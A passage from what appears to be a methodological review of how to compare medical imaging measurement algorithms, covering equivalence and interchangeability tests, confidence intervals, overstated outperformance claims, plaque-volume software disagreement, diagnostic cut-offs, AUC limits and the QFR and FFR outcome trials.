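For B, this is about 45 patients with a margin of 2 points and about 175 with a margin of 1 point.

### Deriving a margin from clinical need

Investigators can choose a margin by working out how a difference of that size would affect patients. For example, suppose doctors give a treatment when ejection fraction is below 40, and the patients' true values are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. About 16% of patients are below 40. Without random error, an algorithm that reads 2 points too high would put only 12% below 40, so about four patients in every 100 would miss the treatment. With a bias of 1 point, about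 two would. Doctors can judge whether four missed patients in 100 are acceptable much more easily than whether a bias of 2 points is.

Another approach is to accept any difference smaller than the usual disagreement between readers. This is weaker because the margin depends on how careful the readers are. In the study of manual tracing described earlier, novices disagreed about twice as much as experienced readers, so the same algorithm could fail at one hospital and pass at another. The ±10 standard that Dembi and colleagues applied to ejection fraction is better justified because it is based partly on treatment thresholds.

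A non-inferiority margin can also let performance decline gradually. If each new version is allowed up to 2 points more error than the one before, the third replacement could have almost 6 points more than the original. Comparing every version with the original prevents this. As with any tolerance, researchers should set the margin before anyone sees the data.

### When the average is equivalent but individual readings are not

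B passes the equivalence test with a margin of 2 points, yet 21% of its readings are more than 5 points from the truth. With 10,000 patients, the confidence interval would shrink to less than ±0.1 points, but 21% of the readings would still be more than 5 points off. If the hospital subtracts 4 points from every reading by A, A also passes the test, and only about 1% of its readings are more than 5 points off. Average equivalence may be enough for a trial that compares groups of patients, but a doctor needs to know how far off an individual reading could be.

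The individual equivalence index compares two kinds of disagreement. One is the disagreement between two readings of a patient when both come from the old method. The other is the disagreement when one reading comes from the old method and one from the new. For a measured quantity, the index can use squared differences:

index = average squared difference between new and old − average squared difference between old and old

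If the errors are independent, this becomes

index = (average difference between the methods)² + variance of the new method − variance of the old method

The index can also use the share of pairs that agree, which is easier to interpret. In the table, two readings agree if they are within 5 points of each other, and the index is the drop in the share of pairs that agree after the change.

| Change | Agreement, both readings old | Agreement, one old and one new | Index |
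|---|---|---|---|
| From B to A | 62% | 57% | 6 points |
| From A to B | 92% | 57% | 36 points |
| From B to A with 4 points subtracted | 62% | 74% | −11 points |

With a margin of 5 percentage points, the corrected version of A can replace B, but the uncorrected version narrowly fails. B falls far short of being able to replace A, because repeat readings by A agree so well. Interchangeability therefore depends on which method the hospital already uses, and it is easier to show when repeat readings by that method agree poorly.

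For AI, the first column requires a second scan of each patient. A deterministic program gives the same result every time it runs on the same scan, so almost any replacement would look bad by comparison.

### An interchangeability study of spine scans

Zanchi, Richard and colleagues (2020), in *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy*, used the index to test a shorter MRI examination. The standard examination combined two types of scan and took almost seven minutes on average. The shorter one replaced one of the scans with an image of the body's fat calculated from the other, which saved nearly three minutes. Although the study compared examinations, and radiologists recorded findings rather than measuring a quantity, the design would also suit algorithms.

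Three radiologists independently read both versions for 50 patients, in separate sessions at least three weeks apart. They looked for eight kinds of finding, such as fractures and narrowed openings for the nerves. For each kind, Zanchi and colleagues calculated how often two radiologists agreed when both used the standard version and when one used the simplified version instead. They considered a drop in agreement of less than 5 percentage points acceptable.

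For abnormal areas in the bone marrow, the radiologists agreed in 688 of 750 comparisons (91.7%) when both used the standard version. The comparisons covered five vertebrae in each of 50 patients, for three pairs of radiologists. When one radiologist used the simplified version, they agreed in 1,361 of 1,500 comparisons (90.7%). The number of comparisons doubles because either member of a pair could use the simplified version. The index is therefore 1.0 percentage point, the largest of the eight.

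Zanchi and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of −1.27 to 1.20 for this index. The estimate is 1.0, so the interval should be centred near 1.0, but it is centred near zero, as are the other seven. Recentring it on the estimate gives roughly −0.2 to 2.2, which is still well below 5, so the conclusion does not change.

The margin is a bigger problem for rare findings. The radiologists reported spondylolysis, a defect in part of a vertebra, at fewer than 1% of the places they checked. If nobody had reported it with the simplified version, agreement would still have been about 99%, and the simplified version would have passed. A margin for a rare finding should apply to the patients who have it.

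Agreement can also stay the same when the number of findings changes. For narrowed nerve openings, the radiologists recorded 40 findings with the simplified version but not the standard one, and 15 with the standard version but not the simplified one. Without a reference standard, nobody can tell whether the extra findings were real. A comparison of measuring programs should likewise report the average difference between them alongside the index.

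### Paired scans and several lesions per patient

Running two algorithms on the same patients makes a comparison much more precise, because patients who are difficult for one algorithm are often difficult for the other. If the two sets of scores have the same standard deviation,

standard deviation of the difference = standard deviation of the scores × √(2 × (1 − correlation))

For example, suppose two segmentation programs have Dice scores with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.7. If both programs are tested on the same 62 images, the standard error of the difference in their average scores is 0.020. With a separate set of 62 images for each program, it would be 0.036. To get the smaller standard error, an investigator must also analyse the scores as pairs rather than as separate groups.

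Several lesions from one patient provide less information than the same number from different patients. When every patient has the same number of lesions,

effective number of lesions = total lesions ÷ (1 + (lesions per patient − 1) × correlation)

Here the correlation is between the errors for two lesions in the same patient. Fifty patients with four lesions each provide 200 lesions, but if the correlation is 0.5, they give only as much information as 80 independent lesions. Ignoring this correlation would make confidence intervals about a third too narrow. Zanchi and colleagues had up to 1,000 locations from 50 patients, so they used generalized estimating equations, a form of regression that accounts for correlation between measurements from the same patient.

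Another solution is to bootstrap whole patients, keeping all of a patient's lesions and both algorithms' results together. One version, the percentile bootstrap, uses the middle 95% of the resampled differences as the confidence interval.

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested how often such intervals contain the true value. They built a smooth distribution from each set of results, using 19 models on each of 24 tasks, and drew 10,000 artificial test sets of each of several sizes from each distribution. A 95% interval should contain the true value in about 95% of these test sets.

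The percentile bootstrap gave the most reliable confidence intervals across settings. A more complicated version, the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, was often slightly better for averages but failed badly for medians, where its intervals became less reliable as the test sets grew. With ten images, bootstrap intervals for the average Dice score contained the true value 88% to 89% of the time, compared with 92.5% for an ordinary t interval. The t interval's advantage had largely disappeared by 50 images. Measures with occasional extreme values, such as the average distance between two outlines, needed more images than the Dice score.

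André and colleagues studied the score of one model at a time on independent cases. Their sample sizes are therefore only a rough guide for studies that compare two algorithms or include several lesions per patient.

### Doubtful claims of outperformance

Many developers publish no confidence intervals. *Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2023) reports a quick survey of three journals, in which more than 90% of the 2022 papers on segmenting three-dimensional images gave none for their trained models. In *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024), Christodoulou and colleagues examined 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. More than half gave no measure of variability and only one gave confidence intervals, yet 83% claimed to outperform the best existing methods.

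In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues then estimated how many such claims could be due to chance. They added 126 papers on classification, where a program assigns each image to a category. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers used a significance test. The median segmentation paper had 62 test images, and the typical lead over the next-best method was 0.01 on the Dice score.

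For each paper, they calculated the probability that the new method was no better than its closest rival, given the published results. They assumed no prior knowledge about which was better. In the earlier example with 62 images, a lead of 0.01 is half the standard error of 0.020, which gives a probability of about 31%. With 620 images, the probability falls to about 5%.

| | Classification | Segmentation |
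|---|---|---|
| Median number of test images | 500 | 62 |
| Papers with a probability above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Papers with a probability above 30% | 58% | 25% |
| Increase in test images needed to support a lead of 0.01 | at least 8 times | 10 times |

Classification needs more images because each one shows only whether the program was right or wrong, while a Dice score summarises thousands of voxels.

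Christodoulou and colleagues did not have the papers' raw data, so they took the correlation between methods from other datasets. Their conclusions held when they used higher or lower correlations. The results for individual papers are less certain. If a claim has a 31% probability of being false, the new method is still more likely to be better than not, but the paper does not contain good evidence for the claim. The same calculation works for errors in volume or ejection fraction.

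### Choosing the best version on the test data

The estimates assume that each developer tested one finished program. Christodoulou and colleagues warn that developers often try different models on the same test images and then publish the best result. With the same standard deviation and correlation as before, the best of 20 equally good versions will by chance score about 0.026 above their average on 62 images, more than twice the typical lead of 0.01. A significance test can't correct for this if it doesn't account for the other versions.

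Developers can avoid the problem by choosing a version on separate data, then running it once on the test images without further changes. They should tune the competing program's settings as thoroughly as their own. Information can also leak from the test images in less obvious ways, for example when a developer uses all the images to standardise brightness before setting some aside for testing.

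### Many algorithms and unstable rankings

Comparing every pair of ten algorithms requires 45 tests. If all ten are equally good and each test has a 5% error rate, there is about a 60% chance that at least one pair will appear significantly different. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.0011. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% ÷ 45, the next smallest with 5% ÷ 44, and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. Comparing nine new algorithms only with the current one requires nine tests.

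When there are many tests, investigators can instead limit the expected share of false positives among the significant results. André and colleagues did this for their 3,078 tests. A claim that all ten algorithms are equivalent needs no correction for multiple testing, because every pair has to pass the equivalence test.

Competitions usually publish a ranking, which can change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the algorithms. In 2018, Maier-Hein and colleagues reviewed biomedical image analysis competitions and found that an algorithm's rank was generally sensitive to the choice of test images, the ranking scheme and the people who drew the reference outlines.

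Chance can have a large effect on which program wins a competition. Suppose ten programs are compared on 62 images, and one is truly 0.01 better than the other nine, which are equally good. With the same standard deviation and correlation as before, the best program would win only about 26% of the time, compared with 10% if all ten were equal.

The ranking scheme matters when a program usually does well but sometimes fails completely:

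| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program P | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 1.33 |
| Program Q | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.67 |

Program Q ranks first if the organisers average the scores, but program P ranks first if they rank the programs on each image and then average the ranks. A hospital would probably prefer Q because its worst result is much better. Organisers can use a bootstrap to show how much chance affects the ranking, but they would also need to repeat the ranking with other measures and, where possible, with other readers' outlines.

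### When an algorithm returns no measurement

A comparison often includes only the patients whom every algorithm could measure, which can hide a difference in how many patients get an accurate measurement. Suppose program X measures every patient and is within 5 points of the truth in 80% of them, while program Y measures 90% of patients and is within 5 points in 85% of those. If X is within 5 points in only 35% of the patients that Y rejects, then both programs are within 5 points in 85% of the patients they both measure, so Y is no more accurate than X in those patients. Across all patients, X gives a measurement within 5 points for 80% and Y for 77%.

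Counting a missing measurement as an error isn't always fair, because staff can see that it is missing and measure by hand, but they may not notice a wrong one. Investigators should report the failure rate, the accuracy in patients measured by both programs, and the share of all patients who received a good measurement. This information is often unavailable for coronary plaque, as it is for ejection fraction.

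*Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (Qin, Moghadasi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed AI measurements of coronary plaque and found that most validation studies excluded unreadable scans before the analysis, often without reporting how many. One study of 258 patients had a failure rate of 1.6%, but it had enrolled only patients whose scans the same company's software had already processed. Single-centre studies of a newer type of scanner excluded 4.5% to 13.9% of patients because of movement, metal or poor image quality.

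### Comparisons of coronary plaque software

Plaque volume shows how far products are from being interchangeable. Qin and colleagues searched for studies in which different software measured the same patients, and found no comparison of the major commercial products large enough to test their agreement. AI agents did much of the screening for the review, and Qin and colleagues read hundreds of records only as abstracts, so they may have missed a study. The comparisons they did find are small:

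| Software | Size of study | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies' tools, one a prototype | 170 patients, 550 lesions | Median total volumes of 67.0 and 50.8 mm³ |
| Three commercial products (2014) | 47 patients | Correlations of 0.55 to 0.68 for plaque without calcium |
| Two products | 24 artery segments | Poorer agreement between products than between two settings of one product |
| One AI product and two general-purpose packages | 26 segments in 19 patients | Correlations with ultrasound inside the artery of 0.85, 0.55 and 0.54 |
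| Two generations of one company's software | 50 patients | Variability between readers of 22.8% and 2.3% |

In the 170-patient study, the average difference between the tools was 45.3 mm³ on conventional CT scanners and 15.0 mm³ on photon-counting scanners, a newer type with finer resolution. Subtracting a fixed amount from one tool's results would therefore not make the two tools match on both types of scanner. The average difference on conventional scanners is much larger than the 16 mm³ gap between the overall medians, which suggests that the tools disagreed most in people with a lot of plaque.

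The 19-patient study suggests that the AI product is more accurate than the general-purpose packages, but the evidence is weak. Even if all 26 segments were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.69 to 0.93 for a correlation of 0.85, and 0.21 to 0.77 for a correlation of 0.55. The AI product's developer paid for the study and employs one of its authors.

In *Comparison of Two Contemporary Quantitative Atherosclerotic Plaque Assessment Tools*, Weichsel, Giesen and colleagues (2024) had two readers use two generations of software on the same 50 patients. The older tool relied mainly on manual outlining, while the newer one used deep learning to propose outlines that the readers could correct. With the newer tool, the correlation between the readers rose from 0.70 to 0.99, and the median time per scan fell from about 460 to 210 seconds.

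This is good evidence that the newer tool makes readers more consistent, but two readers who accept the same proposed outline will agree even if it is wrong. A single reader's repeat measurements with the newer tool differed by only 0.2%, but this excludes the variation that a second scan would add. The results also don't show that a volume from the older tool can be used in place of one from the newer tool.

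Part of the disagreement between products comes from how they classify plaque. In *Advanced quantitative CT for coronary artery disease*, Mihalcioiu, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note that the upper limit for low-attenuation plaque, a fatty type that appears dark on CT, ranges from 30 to 60 HU, and the lower limit for calcified plaque ranges from 130 to 350 HU. They cite an expert consensus that such differences change reported volumes by 20% to 30%.

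Using the same limits everywhere would help, but probably not enough. In the study of 24 segments, measurements from a single product correlated at 0.82 or higher whether its limits were fixed or adapted to the scan. Agreement with the other product was poorer, especially for low-attenuation plaque, and the investigators concluded that the algorithm mattered more than the choice of limits. This is plausible because total plaque volume depends heavily on where a program first outlines the artery's inner and outer walls.

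None of these studies tested interchangeability, but a rough calculation shows how the tools in the 170-patient study might perform. The scan-rescan results of Lenell and colleagues imply that two measurements by the same software are within 39 mm³ of each other about 95% of the time. If both tools were equally repeatable and differed only by a constant amount, 38% of pairs with one reading from each tool would be that close on conventional scanners, where the difference was 45.3 mm³, and 88% on photon-counting scanners, where it was 15.0 mm³. The index would be 57 percentage points on conventional scanners and 7 on photon-counting scanners, so the tools would fail a 5-point margin on both. The repeatability estimate comes from different software and different patients, and assuming the same difference between tools in every patient probably makes them look more interchangeable than they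 are.

### Using one product's threshold with another product

Researchers have proposed treatment rules based on plaque volume. One simulation study that Qin and colleagues describe sorted patients into stages at 100, 250 and 750 mm³ and set a lower cholesterol target at each stage. If a hospital's software gives volumes 25% higher than the software used to set these limits, patients between 200 and 250 mm³ on the original scale would exceed the 250 mm³ limit and receive more intensive treatment because of the hospital's choice of software.

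The scanner can have a similar effect. Qin and colleagues report that photon-counting CT at its highest resolution measured nearly a third less plaque volume than conventional CT. Most published thresholds come from conventional scanners. A patient measured at 300 mm³ on a conventional scanner might measure about 200 mm³ on a photon-counting scanner and be assigned a lower stage.

A hospital could try to convert the threshold by measuring the same patients with both products. If one product consistently reads 25% higher, a threshold of 250 mm³ becomes about 312 mm³. This corrects the average difference but not the disagreement about individual patients. With a correlation of 0.55 to 0.68, as in the 2014 study, knowing one product's volume reduces the standard deviation of the other's by only 16% to 27%. The two products would still place many patients near the threshold on different sides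 of it. Newer products may agree better, but nobody has shown this in a large enough study.

Qin and colleagues conclude that thresholds need either calibration between products or validation of each product against patients' outcomes. Calibration is quicker, but it works for individual patients only if the products also pass a test of individual equivalence. Validation against outcomes doesn't require the products to agree, since each would have its own threshold, but it needs many patients and years of follow-up. A major software update could require repeating the calibration or validation, unless the developer shows that the old and new versions are interchangeable on the same scans.

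## How measurement error affects a diagnosis

A cut-off turns a continuous measurement into a yes-or-no decision, so an error that is harmless for one patient can change the treatment of another. Suppose, as before, that doctors give a treatment when ejection fraction is below 40, and that a patient's true value is 37. If the errors are normally distributed,

probability of a reading above the cut-off = Φ((true value + bias − cut-off) ÷ standard deviation of the random error)

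Algorithm A, with a bias of +4 points and a random error of 2 points, puts this patient above the cut-off 69% of the time. Algorithm B, with no bias and a random error of 4 points, does so 23% of the time. If the hospital subtracts 4 points from every reading by A, A's figure falls to 7%. To reach 7% with B, the hospital would have to average its readings from four independent scans.

For a patient whose true value is 43, who doesn't need the treatment, the uncorrected A almost never reads below 40, while B does 23% of the time. The table extends the calculation to 1,000 patients whose true values have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Of these patients, 159 need the treatment.

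| | Wrongly untreated | Wrongly treated | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 74 | fewer than 1 | 75 |
| Algorithm B | 30 | 47 | 77 |
| Algorithm A, after subtracting 4 | 17 | 22 | 39 |

A and B make almost the same number of errors, but nearly all of A's are missed treatments. B is the better choice if the treatment is safe and missing it is dangerous. If the treatment is risky and helps only a little, the uncorrected A may do less harm. Correcting A's bias halves its total number of errors.

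### When a biased algorithm can be corrected

Subtracting 4 points from A's readings has the same effect as raising A's cut-off from 40 to 44. Either way, A, which is precise but biased, becomes the better algorithm if its bias is known and stable. For patients 3 points from the cut-off on either side, the corrected A beats B if its actual bias is between 2.5 and 5.5 points. The range for mean squared error is wider (about 0.5 to 7.5), so a correction can improve the average error and still make decisions near the cut-off worse.

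A correction can fail, as a comparison of two AI programs shows. In *Precision, prognosis, and clinical performance of rounded and trabecular segmentation*, Joy, Moon and colleagues (2025) trained both programs on the same heart MRI scans. One draws a smooth outline and counts the small muscles inside the left ventricle as blood. The other leaves those muscles out, so it measures a smaller volume for the full ventricle but almost the same amount of blood pumped, which gives a higher ejection fraction. In 4,118 healthy people, the ejection fraction was about 4 percentage points higher on average.

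Joy and colleagues suggest that thresholds may need adjusting to the method, but a single adjustment estimated in healthy people would probably not be enough. Among 1,215 hospital patients, the first program put 117 below 35%, a common threshold for implanting a defibrillator, and the second put 119 below it. If the second program had read 4 points higher in these patients, as it did in healthy people, its count should have been clearly lower. The programs disagreed about 44 patients, and the totals imply that 21 were below 35% only on the first program and 23 only on the second. Subtracting 4 points from the second program's readings would have put more patients below the threshold, but would not have resolved the disagreement about the 23 it already put there.

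Another option is to give each algorithm its own normal range. *Precision measurement of cardiac structure and function in cardiovascular magnetic resonance* (Davies, Augusto and colleagues, 2022) did this after its program's ejection fractions differed from clinicians' by about 2 points. In 98 healthy people, the program's range was 55% to 75%. With so few people, each end of the range is uncertain by nearly 2 points. A normal range also shows only which values are unusual, and a treatment may start to help at a different value.

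Bias can also vary from one scan to the next because of how staff carry out the scan. *Principles of Tracer Kinetic Analysis in Oncology* describes a virtual trial of PET scans for detecting whether breast cancer had responded to chemotherapy. *Principles of Tracer Kinetic Analysis in Oncology, Part II* gives a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 99% for scans done 60 to 65 minutes after the tracer injection. (Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears.) When the delay ranged from 45 to 115 minutes, sensitivity fell to 73% and specificity to 91%. Correcting for the delay improved both, but the correction requires a record of the time.

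### What the area under the ROC curve leaves out

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the cut-off. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy people wrongly classified as having the disease, for every cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease has a more abnormal measurement than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation of the two groups gives 1.

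If the measurements are normally distributed and both groups have the same spread,

AUC = Φ(difference between the group means ÷ √(2 × (s² + e²)))

where s is the standard deviation of the true values within each group and e is that of the measurement error. Suppose the groups' average ejection fractions are 15 points apart and s is 10. A perfect measurement would have an AUC of 0.856. A has 0.851 and B has 0.838.

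A's bias doesn't appear in the formula, because adding the same amount to every reading doesn't change the patients' order. B's larger random error barely lowers the AUC, because patients within each group already differ so much that the total variance rises only from 104 to 116. The AUC would fall to 0.75 only if the random error were about 12 points, six times A's.

Fosgate (2006), in *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios*, found the same pattern by adding simulated errors to a blood test for brucellosis in cattle and water buffalo. Random error lowered the AUC from 0.973 to 0.959, and adding a constant shift to that error, in either direction, left it at 0.959. Although the AUC was the same for both shifts, the number of uninfected animals in the highest result category was typically 6 with one and 13 with the other. A vet who relied on that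 category would have had about twice as many false alarms with the second shift as with the first.

The AUC is still useful for asking whether a biomarker can separate two groups at all, before anyone has chosen a cut-off. Since random error always pulls it towards 0.5, researchers can also estimate what a perfect measurement would achieve. Rosner, Tworoger and Qiu (2015), in *Correcting AUC for Measurement Error*, give a formula derived by Faraggi:

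error-free AUC = Φ(Φ⁻¹(observed AUC) × √(1 + e² ÷ s²))

For B, the correction raises the AUC from 0.838 back to 0.856. It requires repeat measurements to estimate e and assumes normal distributions. Rosner and colleagues developed a version for skewed data and applied it to a urine marker of painkiller use, which they evaluated as a test for poor kidney function. The AUC rose from 0.589 to 0.618, so measurement error was not the main reason the marker performed poorly. A corrected AUC can help researchers decide whether a better algorithm is worth developing, but a hospital that uses B will get the uncorrected AUC of 0.838.

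### Trial size and links with outcome

Precision matters more when a trial measures change. Suppose a trial compares a new treatment with an old one by the change in ejection fraction. For an 80% chance of detecting the treatment's effect at the usual 5% significance level,

patients per group = 15.7 × (variance of true changes + 2 × within-subject variance) ÷ (treatment effect)²

The within-subject variance counts twice in the variance of the measured change because each patient has two scans, while A's bias cancels, as before. If the treatment adds 3 points on average and patients' true changes have a standard deviation of 5, the trial needs 44 patients per group with a perfect measurement, 58 with A and 100 with B.

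Random error adds fewer participants to the required sample when a trial compares groups at a single time. *A note on statistical repeatability and study design for high‐throughput assays* calculates that a trial with a perfect instrument needs 34 participants in total to detect a difference of one standard deviation between two groups. In the ejection fraction example, one standard deviation is 10 points, and the trial would need 36 participants with A and 40 with B.

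Claims about smaller trials often assume that measurement error is the only source of variation. Joy and colleagues estimate that a trial using their second program would need 37% fewer patients than one using a clinician's measurements. Davies and colleagues, using the same collection of repeat scans, estimate a 46% reduction for their program. The 37% follows from the within-subject standard deviations of 2.7 points for the program and 3.4 for the clinician, since (2.7 ÷ 3.4)² is 0.63. But if patients' true changes have a standard deviation of 5 points, the formula above gives a reduction of only 18%. Joy and colleagues call their figure illustrative, and several of them own shares in a company licensed to sell the technology.

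Trial planners can't solve the problem just by scanning patients sooner. Ye and colleagues point out that measurements taken closer together are more strongly correlated, which reduces the number of patients needed, but the treatment has also had less time to work.

Random error also weakens a biomarker's apparent link with outcome, for the same reason that a noisy reference flattens a regression line. If a 10-point fall in ejection fraction truly raises the risk of death by 50%, the estimated increase would be about 48% using A and 42% using B. The loss can be larger for biomarkers that are harder to measure. Ye and colleagues simulated an MRI measure of blood vessel leakiness that predicts whether chemotherapy will eliminate a breast tumour. With their group means and standard deviations, the AUC would be 0.88 without error and 0.80 with a random error of 30 percentage points. Their simulated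 study had only 28 patients, five of whom responded, so it could easily fail to detect a useful biomarker.

Two algorithms can predict outcomes about equally well without being interchangeable. Joy and colleagues compared how well their programs' ejection fractions predicted death or admission for heart failure. The C-index, which extends the AUC to the timing of events, was 0.657 for one program and 0.649 for the other, a negligible difference. Like the AUC, the C-index depends only on how an algorithm ranks the patients, so it can't show whether a fixed threshold will select the same people.

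### Comparing the diagnostic accuracy of two algorithms

When two algorithms measure the same patients, the evidence about which has the higher sensitivity comes from the patients they disagree about. Suppose 100 patients have the disease, and A (after correction) identifies 89 of them and B identifies 81. There are many ways to get these totals:

| | Only A correct | Only B correct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
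| First study | 14 | 6 | 0.12 |
| Second study | 9 | 1 | 0.02 |

McNemar's test calculates the probability of a split at least this uneven if each disagreement were equally likely to favour either algorithm. The second study provides stronger evidence even though the sensitivities are the same. A reader therefore cannot repeat the test from a report that gives only 89% and 81%. The same test compares specificities when applied to people without the disease.

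Sensitivity and specificity should be compared together, because changing the cut-off usually improves one at the expense of the other. In the earlier population of 1,000, the uncorrected A has a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of nearly 100%, while B has 81% and 94%, so neither is better on both.

*Diagnostic Performance of In‐Procedure Angiography‐Derived Quantitative Flow Reserve* (Westra, Andersen and colleagues, 2018) had a clearer result. It tested quantitative flow ratio (QFR), a software estimate of fractional flow reserve (FFR) from X-ray images, against measured FFR. To measure FFR, a doctor threads a pressure wire into a coronary artery and divides the pressure beyond a narrowing by the pressure before it. A value of 0.80 or less usually counts as a reason to widen the artery. In 317 narrowings, QFR had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 87%, compared with 44% and 76%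 for measuring the width of the narrowing on the same images.

Westra and colleagues also compared the AUCs, 0.92 and 0.64, using DeLong's method, which accounts for the correlation between two AUCs from the same patients. With a gap that large, almost any method would have found a difference. The AUCs of A and B differ by only 0.013, and with 100 people in each group, the standard error of that difference would be about as large as the difference. A study that finds no significant difference in AUC may therefore have missed a twofold difference in precision.

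If doctors interpret the output, the result also depends on them. In a multi-reader multi-case study, several doctors read the same patients' images under each condition, for example with and without AI. *Noninferiority and Equivalence Evaluation of Clinical Performance* (Salazar, Romero and colleagues, 2016) used this design to compare four ways of viewing mammograms, including photographs of the film taken with a $450 camera. Seven radiologists read 70 patients' images in all four forms, for a total of 1,960 readings.

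To analyse the AUCs, they calculated a pseudovalue for each patient, radiologist and viewing method:

pseudovalue = number of patients × AUC with everyone − (number of patients − 1) × AUC without this patient

The pseudovalue measures how much one patient contributes to the AUC. Analysis of variance can then separate the effect of the viewing method from differences between radiologists and between patients. The differences between radiologists matter because adding patients can't make up for having too few radiologists. If the benefit of an AI tool varies between radiologists with a standard deviation of 0.04 in AUC, a five-radiologist study's estimate of the average benefit has a standard error of at least 0.018, however many images they read.

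Salazar and colleagues' detailed results don't support their summary's claim that all four methods were equivalent within a margin of 0.1. For AUC, images from the specialised film digitiser failed the equivalence test against both the original digital images and the printed film, and would have needed margins of 0.133 and 0.118 to pass. The 0.1 margin was also generous, since in the ejection fraction example a loss of 0.1 in AUC would correspond to an increase in random error from 2 points to 12.

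### Finding a lesion before measuring it

A program that measures tumours often has to find them first, and the program that finds the most tumours may not measure them most accurately. Suppose program P finds 95% of tumours and measures 70% of those accurately, while program Q finds 80% and measures 90% of those accurately, with the same number of false alarms. Q accurately measures 72% of all tumours and P about 67%. But if a tumour that is found but measured badly counts half as much as one measured accurately, P scores 0.81 and Q scores 0.76.

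Liu and colleagues describe the estimation ROC curve, which combines detection and measurement. The investigator defines a utility score for how good each measurement is. The curve plots the average utility, with missed tumours counting as zero, against the false-alarm rate at every detection threshold. The area under it summarises performance on both tasks. The example of P and Q shows that the ranking can depend on the utility score, so investigators should choose the score with doctors before seeing the results. The method also requires knowing which patients have tumours and how large the tumours are. Liu and colleagues note that techniques for comparing algorithms without a reference still treat detection and measurement separately.

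### Programs that report many features

Some programs report dozens of radiomic features for each tumour. One program may measure some of these more precisely, while another does better on the rest. Averaging the errors over all the features would not establish which program is better, because some features may be irrelevant to the decision and errors in others may cancel out, as the errors in two ultrasound volume measurements can when an ejection fraction is calculated from them.

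Liu and colleagues propose judging such programs by the decision that their features support, such as whether a tumour is malignant. The investigator puts each program's features into a prediction model and compares the models' accuracy on new patients. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show how well either program measures anything. A sophisticated model could also predict well despite poor measurements, so the models should have the same design and be trained on the same patients.

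Testing on new patients is essential because some features in a large set will appear significant by chance, as happens when many algorithms are compared. According to *False Discovery Rates in PET and CT Studies with Texture Features*, many studies made this worse by trying many cut-offs for each feature and reporting the best one. This exaggerates the feature's link with outcome, and the best cut-off usually differs in the next set of patients.

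### Does accurate measurement lead to better outcomes?

QFR has an unusually complete record, from accuracy studies to trials with patient outcomes. Westra and colleagues found that it differed from FFR by only 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06. But when FFR was between 0.75 and 0.84, the two methods agreed about treatment in only 71% of cases, compared with 93% or more elsewhere. QFR's errors were no larger in this range, but they changed the treatment decision more often because FFR was close to the cut-off. Random error with a standard deviation of 0.06 puts a narrowing with an FFR of 0.78 above the cut-off 37% of the time. Some of the disagreement may also come from error in the pressure wire's measurements.

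The FAVOR III Europe trial then randomly assigned 2,000 patients to treatment guided by QFR or by the wire. Within a year, 6.7% of the QFR group and 4.2% of the wire group had died, had a heart attack or needed an unplanned procedure on their arteries. According to TCTMD's *QFR No Match for FFR in Guiding Revascularizations* (2024), European guidelines had only recently given QFR their strongest class of recommendation. *Quantitative flow ratio versus fractional flow reserve* (Andersen, Holm and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rates after two years were 9.7% and 7.4%. The difference was no longer statistically significant, and all of it arose in the first year.

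One possible reason is that hospitals measured QFR less well in the trial than in the accuracy study. In *Repeatability and quality assessment of QFR in the FAVOR III Europe trial*, Kristensen, Holm and colleagues had a central laboratory repeat the measurements on the trial's images. The limits of agreement were −0.26 to 0.29, which implies that the differences had a standard deviation of 0.14. The two sets of measurements implied the same treatment decision in only 72% of arteries. The same kind of comparison in Westra and colleagues' study gave a standard deviation of 0.07, but those hospitals had received daily feedback on their technique. These results show that accuracy in a closely supervised study can be a poor guide to accuracy in use, though they don't prove that measurement error caused the extra events.

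The error may also have depended on the artery. *FAVOR III Europe* (2024), a summary from the American College of Cardiology, notes that narrowings in the circumflex artery and one of its branches were more than twice as likely to count as significant by QFR. Westra and colleagues found no significant difference in error between arteries, but only 73 of their 317 narrowings were in those two vessels. If the bias differs between arteries, subtracting a single number can't correct it in all of them.

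Vessel FFR, a rival estimate from X-ray images, had nearly the same accuracy in validation. *Current and Future Applications of Computational Fluid Dynamics in Coronary Artery Disease* lists a study in which its average difference from the wire was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.064 and an AUC of 0.93. Yet in the outcome trial described in ACC's *FAST III* (2026), 7.5% of patients in both the vessel FFR and wire groups had an event within a year. Taken at face value, this means that accuracy statistics can't predict which product will be safe.

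The two trials' results may also differ by chance. The difference between the algorithm and wire groups was 2.5 percentage points in FAVOR III Europe and zero in FAST III. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between these results runs from about −0.5 to 5.5 percentage points, so the trials don't establish that one product is safer than the other.

Two trials also suggest that patients can have similar outcomes even when software doesn't agree closely with the reference. In FAST III, 45% of patients in the vessel FFR group had a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 36% in the wire group. A trial of FFRangio, an AI-assisted product, had a similar result. ACC's *ALL-RISE* (2026) gives event rates of 6.9% with FFRangio and 7.1% with the wire, and ACC's later review, also titled *ALL-RISE* (2026), reports that doctors treated 44% of narrowings in the FFRangio group and 35% in the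 wire group. The software must have classified many narrowings differently from the wire, but patients did equally well for a year. However, about nine more patients in every 100 in FAST III had a procedure, with no visible benefit. A trial that counts only deaths, heart attacks and later procedures can miss this downside of measurement error.

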